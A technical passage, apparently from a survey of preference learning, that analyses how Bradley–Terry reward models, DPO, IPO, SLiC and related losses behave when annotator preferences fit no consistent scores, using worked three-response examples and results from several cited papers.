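Unanimous votes cause a worse problem, because no finite scores minimise the loss. If everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the loss on that pair is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the score gap. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as $d$ grows. With more responses, the scores diverge whenever the responses can be split into two groups, one of which has won every comparison between them.

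True probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1, but small samples are often unanimous. A response that 90% of annotators prefer wins all ten votes 35% of the time. With a single vote on each pair of A, B and C, the votes form a ranking 77.5% of the time, and the scores then grow without bound. Otherwise the votes form a cycle, and the best scores are all equal. Since many preference datasets have one vote per pair, a model with a free score for every response would seldom have a finite solution. Real reward models return finite scores because they share parameters across prompts, developers penalise large scores, or training stops early.

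Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of squared scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. For a unanimous pair, however, the fitted gap then depends on $\lambda$. If one such pair is the whole dataset, the gap is 3.9 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5.8 with $\lambda = 0.001$. Hays and colleagues assume a cap on score gaps, which has the same drawback, because the fitted gap for a unanimous pair equals the cap. The cap is reasonable for the language model rankings they study, where the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, but less reasonable for comparing a correct answer with an obviously wrong one.

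Many settings of a neural network's weights give identical scores, so only the scores can have a unique limit. The loss is convex in the scores when they can be chosen freely, but it is not convex in the network's weights, so training may stop somewhere other than the minimum. The limits calculated below assume that training reaches the minimum.

### The closest choice probabilities

For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can say what "closest" means pair by pair. Let $p$ be the true probability that the first response in a pair wins and $q$ the fitted one. The expected loss on that pair is

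$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, the loss that remains even when $q = p$, because votes vary. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero only when $q = p$. Now let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that involve responses $i$ and $j$, whoever wins. Adding up over pairs gives

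$$L(s) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,H(p_{ij}) + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any class of score functions. The scores $s$ appear only in the second sum, so the pseudo-true scores minimize the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the comparison distribution. A pair that annotators never see has weight zero, so the model can be arbitrarily wrong about it without increasing the loss.

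KL divergence is also larger for overconfident estimates than for underconfident ones with errors of similar size. If 90% of annotators prefer a response, the divergence is 0.037 nats for a fitted probability of 0.80 and 0.144 nats for one of 0.99. When the Bradley–Terry model can't fit every preference exactly, its fitted probabilities for strong preferences tend to be too close to 0.5.

### Fitted wins equal observed wins

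To find the minimum, differentiate the loss with respect to one score. The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to its score gap is $q - p$, so at the minimum every response $i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of all comparisons that response $i$ wins in the data. The left-hand side is the share that the fitted model predicts for it, given the same opponents. The fitted model can be wrong about every pair, but its predicted total number of wins for each response must match the data.

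In the running example with equal counts, A wins 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 of its two comparisons on average, B wins 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, and C wins 0.50. With C's score fixed at 0, the only scores that predict these totals are 0.96 for A and 1.25 for B, so B ranks first even though most annotators prefer A to B.

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.030 |
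| B over C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.052 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.035 |

All three errors are the same size, about 0.12. If the model underrates A against B, it has to overrate A against C by the same amount to keep A's total right, and the same reasoning applies to B and C.

The average excess loss over the three pairs is 0.039 nats, on top of the 0.56 nats that no predictor can avoid. The earlier figures of 0.026 and 0.61 also include pairs that compare a response with itself, which make up a third of all pairs and have no excess loss.

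A reward model with shared parameters satisfies a weaker condition. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero at the minimum, so the average value of each feature among the winners is the same in the data as under the fitted model. For example, if length is a feature, the predicted winners have the same average length as the real ones. The model may still predict the wrong number of wins for any particular response.

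### How often annotators see each pair

The dataset's designer chooses the weights $w_{ij}$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons connect all the responses, the weights do not affect the limit, because the true scores make every KL term zero at once. If the model fails, some pairs must fit badly, and the weights determine which ones. The table shows the limit for six designs, with the same annotators and C's score fixed at 0.

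| Comparisons A–B : B–C : A–C | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1.25 | B | 0.039 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | tie | 0.028 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 1.17 | 1.03 | A | 0.013 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 2.40 | 2.20 | A | 0 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 0.41 | 2.20 | B | 0 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | A | 0 |

Comparing A with B more often makes an error on that pair add more to the loss, so the fit moves towards the majority's preference for A. The two rankings tie when annotators see A and B exactly three times as often as each of the other pairs.

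More data cannot settle which ranking is right. Suppose two labs show these responses to the same annotators, one using equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and the other using ten times as many A–B comparisons. As votes accumulate, each lab becomes surer of its own ranking. Neither has made a statistical mistake. They are estimating different quantities, because what each lab estimates depends on how often it compares each pair.

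The excess loss doesn't help in choosing between them. It falls from 0.039 to 0.013 nats as A–B comparisons become more common, but only because the pairs the model fits badly get less weight. The model fits the last three designs perfectly because two pairs form no loop, yet these designs are the most misleading. Without A–C comparisons, for example, the model gives A a 92% chance of beating C instead of 60%.

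A developer who knows how many times each pair was compared can partly correct for uneven counts. If A–B has ten times as many records as each other pair, giving each A–B record a weight of one tenth makes the scores converge to the same limit as equal counts would. Refitting with different weights is also an easy check for misspecification, and scores that shift by more than sampling noise are a sign of it. But reweighting cannot replace comparisons that nobody made, and the developer still has to decide which comparison distribution to aim for.

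### The Borda ranking and its limits

With equal counts, the limit has a simple interpretation. A response's Borda score is simply its average win rate against the others, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put the responses in the order of their Borda scores. Their proof is by contradiction, but the win-matching condition gives a shorter one. Imagine that each response also meets a copy of itself, with a 50% chance of winning. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, this adds one half to both sides of the condition, which becomes

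$$F(s_i) = \tfrac12 + \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}, \qquad F(t) = \sum_{j} \sigma(t - s_j).$$

The function $F$ is increasing and is the same for every response, so a response with a larger right-hand side has a larger score. The right-hand side ranks the responses in Borda order, so the scores do too. A penalty on squared scores adds an increasing term to $F$, which doesn't change the order. In the running example, the Borda order is B, A, C.

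The theorem does not establish that the Borda order is a good one. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population whose choice probabilities match those of the running example, except that 0.60 replaces 0.55. The response in A's position wins both its majority votes and has more than twice the average utility of the one in B's position, but it comes second in the Borda order.

The proof fails when the counts differ, because each response then has its own function, $F_i(t) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(t - s_j)$, which depends on its mix of opponents. The fitted scores account for the strength of those opponents, as chess ratings do, so the order need not follow raw win rates either. When annotators never compare A with C, B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, but A gets the higher score because all of its comparisons were against B.

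A version of the theorem still holds for one common unequal design, in which both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the same policy. If the policy produces response $j$ with probability $q_j$, the weight of the pair $(i, j)$ is proportional to $q_i q_j$. The factor $q_i$ cancels from the condition for response $i$, which leaves the same increasing function of $t$, $\sum_j q_j\,\sigma(t - s_j)$, for every response. The ranking therefore follows each response's win rate against a random sample from the policy.

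For A, B and C, this puts A first if C makes up less than a seventh of the policy's output, and B first if C makes up more. If training makes the policy produce C less often and the developer then collects new comparisons, the fitted order of A and B can reverse even though no annotator has changed her mind.

Copies can have the same effect. If a dataset with equal counts contains five identical copies of B, A and B tie, and with six, A ranks first. Hays and colleagues show that copies can matter even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, because each copy gets its own random votes and one copy may do well by chance. Unlike the shift caused by misspecification, this advantage vanishes as votes accumulate.

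The result also depends on the loss. Makur and Singh fit scores with a random walk that tends to move from a response to one that beats it, and they rank responses by how much time the walk spends at each. Their ranking can differ from the Borda ranking after a small departure from the model. With equal counts and freely chosen scores, maximum likelihood always gives the Borda ranking, however large the departure. On the running example, the random walk gives scores of 1.07 for A and 1.22 for B. Under a correct model, both methods would approach the same scores.

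The equivalence can fail even with equal counts if the reward model is restricted. Suppose the model's only feature is length, A is long, and B and C are equally short. The model must then give B and C the same score. A beats the short responses 57.5% of the time on average, so its score is 0.30 higher than theirs, and A ranks first. A large network is far less restricted, but the theorem applies to it only to the extent that it can adjust each response's score independently.

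### How far a small modelling error can move the answer

The departure from the Bradley–Terry model in the running example is large. If annotators nearly follow the model, whether the fitted scores are nearly right depends on what "nearly right" means.

If the average excess loss is small, the fitted choice probabilities are close to the true ones, on average, for the pairs that annotators compare. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2$, so an average excess loss of $e$ means the root-mean-square error in the fitted probabilities is at most $\sqrt{e/2}$. With equal counts in the running example, this bound is 0.14 and the actual error is 0.12.

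Rankings are more fragile, because an error of only five percentage points on A versus B is enough to reverse the 55% majority for A. By Pinsker's inequality, an error that large adds at least 0.0017 nats to the average loss over the three pairs. Any fit with a smaller excess loss therefore ranks A and B in the majority order, but few developers could measure excess loss that precisely, since they do not know how much of the total loss is unavoidable.

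Predictions for unseen pairs can be even worse. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options $i$, $j$ and $k$ where the model has learned two of the choice probabilities and infers the third. Suppose $k$ beats $j$ 2% of the time. Raising the learned probability of $i$ over $k$ by about two percentage points, from 0.9801 to 0.9999, then raises the implied probability of $i$ over $j$ by almost fifty, from 0.50 to 0.995. (The paper gives 0.96 for the last figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

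This happens because small changes in a probability near 1 correspond to large changes in the score gap. As the probability rises from 0.9801 to 0.9999, the gap grows from 3.9 to 9.2. Gaps this large are hard to estimate from votes. If 99% of annotators prefer a response, a sample of 100 votes is unanimous 37% of the time.

The problem arises only with near-certain preferences. If the two learned probabilities were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that the third probability would change more than twice as fast as the first in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But a developer who pairs good responses with deliberately bad ones will collect many near-certain preferences.

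Xu and Kankanhalli also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, the second beat the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preference probabilities from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps did not occur where the formula predicts, and the researchers suspect that the model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties contributed. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that such jumps occur than it does for the formula as their explanation.

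Researchers have studied sensitivity to misspecification more thoroughly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions rather than from comparisons. It also assumes a model of behaviour, usually that people are more likely to take actions of higher value. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about how errors in that model affect the inferred reward. It measures the error by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

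The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the force on a joystick. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person deviates from the model exactly at the recorded actions. In the paper's example, the person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose actions in a narrow window around the recorded one, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. If the window is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the single recorded action becomes overwhelming evidence about the reward, and inference using the assumed model doesn't account for it. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, which seems right, since people's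 quirks would not normally fall exactly on the recorded actions.

The encouraging result assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere, for both the person and the model. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the KL divergence, which measures the modelling error. Cutting that divergence to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the distance between the inferred and true parameters.

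In the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding curvature in the score gap is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. It is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.0099 for a 99% preference, so the factor $2/c$ rises from 8 to about 200. Xu and Kankanhalli describe the same weakness, that the data constrain the scores only loosely when preferences are nearly certain.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They gave simulated players biases such as short-sightedness or false beliefs about the controls, and they built one player by imitating ten real people. In each case the reward error shrank as the assumed model came closer to the player's behaviour. This is reassuring, but each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, and a reward model for text has far more to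 estimate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues never establish when the curvature condition holds, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. The running example supports the second objection. Going from equal counts to ten times as many A–B comparisons moves the scores a distance of only 0.30 but changes which response is best, while doubling every score moves them 1.58 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This suits a developer who only maximises reward. With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward matters too, because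 doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model robust, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if every reward that explains the person's behaviour under that model lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward. They also require that some reward can always explain the behaviour. A, B and C fail this requirement because no scores reproduce their choice probabilities. The conclusion therefore applies most directly to a different kind of misspecification, in which scores fit the choices perfectly but are still wrong. This can happen when people judge by regret and the developer assumes they judge by summed reward. Scores can be wrong in this way even when the excess loss is small.

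*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which reward inference still works when each standard model of behaviour is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a broader view and considers how much misspecification one must remove in practice before the inferred reward becomes accurate. The amount depends on the kind of misspecification. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person could really choose between. If a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits, a robot that does not know this will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks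 were available, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer who cannot avoid a mistake may be able to choose a safer one.

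## Which properties survive under which loss

In the running example, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks B above A with equal numbers of comparisons, although 55% of annotators prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model is wrong for these votes, and two other losses, IPO and SLiC, do not assume it. They work with any choice probabilities, which *Cal-DPO* (2024) names as a potential advantage. But both still give each response a single score, and neither puts A first in this example. Whether changing the loss helps depends on which property of the answer the developer needs.

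### From majority signs to choice probabilities

At a minimum, a developer might want the score difference in a pair to have the right sign, meaning that the response most annotators prefer gets the higher score. She might also want the right order of all responses, including pairs that nobody compared. If the score is a weighted sum of features, she might want the right direction of the weight vector, which sets the relative weights of the features, such as accuracy counting twice as much as brevity. The direction determines the order of any set of responses and the relative sizes of score gaps. Getting the score differences themselves right also requires the right scale. Choice probabilities are the most demanding, because they require both the right score differences and the right link function.

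The table shows which of these properties the Bradley–Terry loss recovers with unlimited data. The entries for unconstrained scores assume that every pair is compared equally often.

| What fails | Majority signs | Order | Direction | Score differences | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Link only, free scores | yes | yes | – | no | no |
| Link only, linear scores, elliptical features | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
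| Link only, linear scores, other features | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | no | no |
| No scores fit the votes | not guaranteed | by average win rate | – | – | no |
| Network cannot express the scores | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | no | no |

Pooling annotators with different utilities usually leads to the fifth row, because pooled votes rarely fit any set of scores exactly. A wrong link does much less damage than having no scores that fit, and most losses proposed to replace Bradley–Terry change only the link.

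### Four losses on the same votes

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO, IPO and SLiC each minimise the average of $f(u)$, where $u$ is the score gap in favour of the response that won the vote, and differ in their choice of $f$. Ideally, one would minimise the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the losing response has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of votes predicted wrongly. But this loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move the scores. The three methods replace it with convex functions that slope downwards at $u = 0$.

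DPO uses the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-u})$. IPO uses a squared loss, $(u-1)^2$ up to scale, which also penalises leads that are too large. SLiC uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-u)$, which is zero once the winner leads by 1. The version of SLiC in *3D-Properties* (2024) also has an adjustable margin and a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response, but the comparison here uses only the hinge.

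The next table gives the result for A, B and C with equal counts and C's score fixed at 0. The last column is the share of votes that the fitted scores predict correctly, counting a tie as half right.

| Loss | Best gap for one pair on its own | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first | Votes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log-odds | 0.96 | 1.25 | B | 65.0% |
| Squared (IPO) | $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$ | $0.217/\tau$ | $0.283/\tau$ | B | 65.0% |
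| Hinge (SLiC) | 1, in the majority's favour | 1 | 1 | tie | 66.7% |
| 0–1 | any, in the majority's favour | above B | above C | A | 68.3% |

All four losses agree with the majority on any single pair taken alone. They differ across the three pairs together because A's lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. A's majority over B is slim, so going against it adds little to the loss.

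The trade-off is clearest with the hinge loss. Up to a gap of 1, widening the gap between B and C lowers the loss by 0.8 per unit, compared with 0.2 for A and C and 0.1 for A and B. The best scores therefore put B one unit above C and A level with B. Raising A further would lower the loss on A–B by 0.1 per unit but raise it on A–C by 0.4, because the 60% of votes for A over C already add no loss, while the loss from the 40% against keeps growing. Lowering A would raise the loss on both pairs. A and B therefore stay tied until annotators see that pair four times as often as each of the other pairs. Under the logistic and squared losses, they tie only when that ratio is exactly 3.

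These two losses agree because, for both, $f'(u)+f'(-u)$ is the same for every $u$, so the votes affect the minimum only through each response's total number of wins. With equal counts, any loss with this property ranks responses by average win rate, which is the Borda order.

Other convex losses need not follow the Borda order in general, but none of the smooth ones puts A first here. Suppose A and B tie at a height $t$ above C, where $t$ is the best height for a tie. Between them they win 75% of their comparisons with C, so at the best height the loss must be three times as steep at $-t$ as at $t$. Now raise A slightly. The pair A–B improves at a rate of $0.1\,|f'(0)|$. The pair A–C gets worse at a rate of

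$$0.4\,|f'(-t)| - 0.6\,|f'(t)| = 0.2\,|f'(-t)|.$$

A convex loss that is decreasing at zero is at least as steep at $-t$ as at 0, so the damage is at least twice the gain. Lowering A reduces the loss instead, and B ends up first. This result applies to the exponential loss used in boosting and to the squared hinge, both of which Tang and colleagues list as possible new training methods.

The choice among these losses may matter less in practice than their different assumptions suggest. Tang and colleagues show that every smooth loss in the family is approximately a squared loss when score gaps are small. They also used each loss to train models to summarise text, and had another language model compare the summaries. Peak performance was similar across the losses, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than that of $f$.

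### What IPO aims for

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They were mainly concerned with unanimous votes, which make the Bradley–Terry scores diverge and lead DPO to push the losing response's probability towards zero, however large the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

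They therefore began with an objective that contains no scores. The policy should produce responses that beat those of some fixed policy $\mu$ as often as possible, without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \text{ over } y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Let $w(y)$ be the average win rate of $y$ against responses from $\mu$. The objective is then ordinary KL-penalised training with $w$ as the reward and $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$, so, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also sets out, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau}$. Write $h(y,y')$ for the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For the best policy,

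$$h(y,y') = \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\tau}.$$

Nobody observes $w$ directly, but single votes are enough. The IPO loss for one record is

$$\Big(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

If a share $p$ of annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, the expected loss on that pair is

$$p\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + (1-p)\Big(h+\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 = \Big(h - \frac{p-\frac12}{\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

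The last term does not depend on the policy, so the target for the pair is $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$. Even a unanimous pair has a finite target, $1/(2\tau)$, which is what Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set out to achieve.

For A over B, B over C and A over C, the targets are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, each divided by $\tau$. A policy has only one log ratio for each response, so $h$ is always a difference of scores, even if the derivation doesn't use scores. The value for A over C must therefore equal the sum of the other two. No policy can meet all three targets, because the first two add up to $0.45/\tau$ and the third is $0.10/\tau$. With equal counts, least squares gives each response the average of its targets against all three responses, counting zero against itself. Before division by $\tau$, the scores are 0.05 for A, 0.117 for B and −0.167 for C, which equal their average win rates minus one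 half.

So IPO drops the logistic link and keeps the scores, which A, B and C do not fit. But if both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$ and the policy can take any form, IPO is consistent for average win rates whatever people's preferences look like, while the logistic loss recovers only the order of those rates.

When the Bradley–Terry model is right, IPO can distort the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose three responses have true scores of 4, 1 and 0, so the upper gap is three times the lower one. The logistic loss recovers that ratio, but IPO converges to a ratio of 2.35 because win rates flatten out near 100%. A developer who wants to know how often a response beats the others may still prefer IPO's answer, but IPO has the same weakness as DPO if the goal is to recover the majority order.

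### Right signs and the calibration inequality

A theorem in statistics shows that minimizing any convex loss $f$ that slopes downwards at zero, such as the logistic loss, gives the right sign for every majority preference. The theorem assumes a predictor that reads both responses and can output any gap $g$ for each pair, with no requirement that gaps add up. If a share $p$ above one half prefers the first response, the expected loss is $p f(g) + (1-p) f(-g)$. Its slope at $g=0$ is $(2p-1)f'(0)$, which is negative, so the minimum lies at a positive gap. Statisticians call such a loss Fisher consistent for the sign.

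Wills and colleagues apply this to DPO and add a bound for predictors that are close to the minimum but not at it. Let $P$ be the share of votes that a predictor gets right and $L$ its expected logistic loss, and let $P^*$ and $L^*$ be the best values that any pairwise predictor can reach. Then

$$P^* - P \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{L-L^*}.$$

The loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic loss, a bound called a calibration inequality. To prove it, suppose people choose one response in a pair with probability $p > \tfrac12$ and the predictor favors the other. The predictor's accuracy on that pair is $1-p$ instead of $p$, a loss of $2p-1$. Its predicted probability $q$ for the more popular response is below one half, so by Pinsker's inequality the excess logistic loss on the pair is at least $2(p-q)^2$, which is at least $2(p-\tfrac12)^2$. This gives the bound for a single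 pair. Averaging over pairs preserves it, because the average of square roots is never above the square root of the average.

For an unrestricted predictor, the inequality implies that accuracy approaches its maximum as the excess loss approaches zero. Reward models and DPO policies predict with score differences, so their excess loss cannot reach zero unless the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the running example, the lowest excess loss they can reach is 0.039 nats, and at that value the inequality guarantees only that accuracy is within 28 percentage points of its maximum. The actual shortfall is 3.3 points, all of it from ranking B above A. The inequality guarantees the majority order of A and B only when the excess loss is below 0.00056 nats, which is far lower than any scores can achieve in this example.

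A sharper inequality would not fix this. Scores in the order A, B, C have all three signs right, but any scores that put A above B have an excess logistic loss of at least 0.044 nats, compared with 0.039 for the best scores overall. Fisher consistency concerns the minimiser among all pairwise predictors, and its guarantee does not extend to the minimiser among score differences.

Tang and colleagues state the result for unrestricted pairwise predictors and only conjecture that some of it carries over to scores when the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right. In the running example, which departs far from the model, the result does not carry over.

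### Consistency within a restricted class

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, try to build the restriction into the theory. They compare a model with the best model in its own class, such as the best set of scores, instead of the best conceivable predictor. A guarantee then takes the form

$$\text{ranking shortfall} + M_{0\text{–}1} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\text{excess training loss} + M_f\big),$$

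where both shortfall and excess are relative to the best in the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The terms $M$ are minimisability gaps. Each measures how much lower the loss could go if one could pick a different member of the class for every pair.

For A, B and C with free scores, $M_{0\text{–}1}$ is zero because a single order gets all three signs right. For the logistic loss, the gap is 0.039 nats because separate scores for each pair could match every vote share exactly. A perfectly trained model has no excess loss within its class, but $\Gamma$ still applies to the 0.039, which again gives 28 points with $\Gamma$ taken from the calibration inequality. The framework covers misspecified choice models, as Mohri and Zhong point out, but it does so by adding an amount that no training can remove.

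The paper's main theorem, however, states that for classes typical of neural networks, every bound of this form gives no guarantee. The proof uses one pair of nearly identical responses that all annotators rank the same way. Suppose no network in the class can give the pair a score gap larger than some tiny $\varepsilon$. A network that scores everything zero has a logistic loss of 0.693 on this pair, and the best network in the class improves on that by only about $\varepsilon/2$. So the zero network has almost no excess loss, but it ranks the pair wrongly every time under the paper's rule for ties. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, $\Gamma$ has to allow an error of 100% even when the excess loss is zero.

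The proof does not fully support the paper's abstract, which describes this as a case where minimising the loss to zero leaves the ranking error high. In the example, the loss never falls much below 0.693, and the network that minimises it ranks the pair correctly. The theorem shows that nearly minimising the loss does not guarantee a low ranking error if the data may consist entirely of pairs that the network can barely tell apart.

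The theorem also needs a limit on the size of the scores. Mohri and Zhong say that language models meet this condition because they are continuous, but a network with unbounded outputs can make the score gap between any two responses it distinguishes as large as needed. Their own exception, a finite set of unanimous pairs that the model can separate, depends on these gaps being able to grow without limit. The theorem is best taken as a warning about near-duplicates and fine-tuning methods that restrict how far scores can move.

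If every model in the class scored the two responses in every pair at least $\gamma$ apart, the ranking shortfall under the DPO loss would be at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, plus the gap terms. A continuous network cannot maintain this separation, because if a gradual change in the prompt reverses which response scores higher, the score difference must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put a margin of $\gamma$ into the loss, replacing $f(u)$ with $f(u-\gamma)$. In a variant called SA-DPO, the margin grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses.

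In the running example, B stays first under a uniform margin $\gamma$ of any size, because the shifted logistic loss is still smooth and convex. A margin that varies between pairs can change the winner. Suppose B and C are near-copies, as in the example's first explanation, and get no margin, while both pairs that include A get a margin of 2. Then A comes first, 0.21 ahead of B. With a margin of 1, B is first again. The votes are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on a constant that the developer chose.

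The experiments support SA-DPO's performance better than they support the explanation for it. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B trained with SA-DPO ranked 79.0% of clearly different pairs correctly, against 76.6% with DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs, it ranked 70.0% correctly with SA-DPO and 59.0% with DPO. The stated explanation is that SA-DPO no longer forces artificial separation between near-synonyms. But in a test on 100 such pairs, SA-DPO separated them more than DPO did, with a reported final margin of about 6.3 against about 1.7.

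Another experiment supports the paper's claim that models with a limited score range get better guarantees from losses that rise faster on misranked pairs. With a margin of 1 on Anthropic's human preference data, accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for a cubed hinge. Human votes on open-ended answers are too inconsistent for any model to predict 99.7% of new ones, so these accuracies probably measure how quickly each loss fits the training votes.

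### When only the link is wrong

If every response has a true score and the developer is wrong only about the link, minimizing the loss still ranks the responses correctly, provided that every pair is compared equally often and $f(u)-f(-u)$ falls as $u$ rises. All four losses above meet the second condition, though the hinge may produce ties. Suppose response $i$ has a higher true score than response $j$ but a lower fitted score. Since $i$ beats $j$ more than half the time and beats every other response at least as often as $j$ does, swapping their fitted scores lowers the loss, so the original scores did not minimize it.

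No increasing link fits the comparisons among A, B and C. The argument fails for them because swapping the scores of A and B improves the fit for A versus B but worsens it for the comparisons with C.

Score differences do not survive. In the earlier example, the true scores are 4, 2 and 0, and 10% of answers are random. If every pair is compared equally often, the scores fitted with the logistic loss converge to 3.05, 1.53 and 0. Their order is right, but the gaps between them are about a quarter too small.

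If some pairs are never compared, even the order of the fitted scores can be wrong. Suppose 10% of answers are again random, and annotators compare only A with X, B with Y, and Y with X. The true scores are 4 for A, 3.6 for B, 1.8 for Y and 0 for X. Random answers shrink the largest log-odds most, so the log-odds for A over X fall from 4 to 2.65, while those for B over Y and for Y over X each fall from 1.8 to 1.53. Because the comparisons form no loops, the logistic loss fits all three log-odds exactly. With X fixed at 0, B gets a score of 3.06 and A only 2.65, although A is truly better.

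### Recovering the direction of the weights

Real reward models do not fit a separate, unconstrained score for each response. In the simplest restricted case, the score is a weighted sum of features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. *Statistical inference for counting processes under shape heterogeneity* (2023), which deals with event data rather than preferences, states the general rule that a wrong link function usually biases the estimated weights, but that their relative sizes can still be right if the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution. In such a distribution, the surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, as in a multivariate normal distribution. David Brillinger proved a version for normal features in 1983, Paul Ruud proved one for choice models the same year, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan gave a general treatment in 1989.

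The argument works for any convex loss. Let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' features and $\eta$ the true weights, so that the probability of a win depends on $z$ only through the true score gap $\eta^\top z$. For any other weights $b$, the predicted gap $b^\top z$ can vary among comparisons with the same true gap, but this variation is independent of which response wins. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each predicted gap with its mean given the true gap therefore cannot increase the expected loss.

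If $z$ is elliptically distributed around zero, that mean is proportional to the true gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b^\top z \mid \eta^\top z\big] = c\,\eta^\top z.$$

The replacement is then a linear score with weights $c\eta$, so the best weights are a multiple of the true ones. The multiple is positive because the response with the higher true score wins more often.

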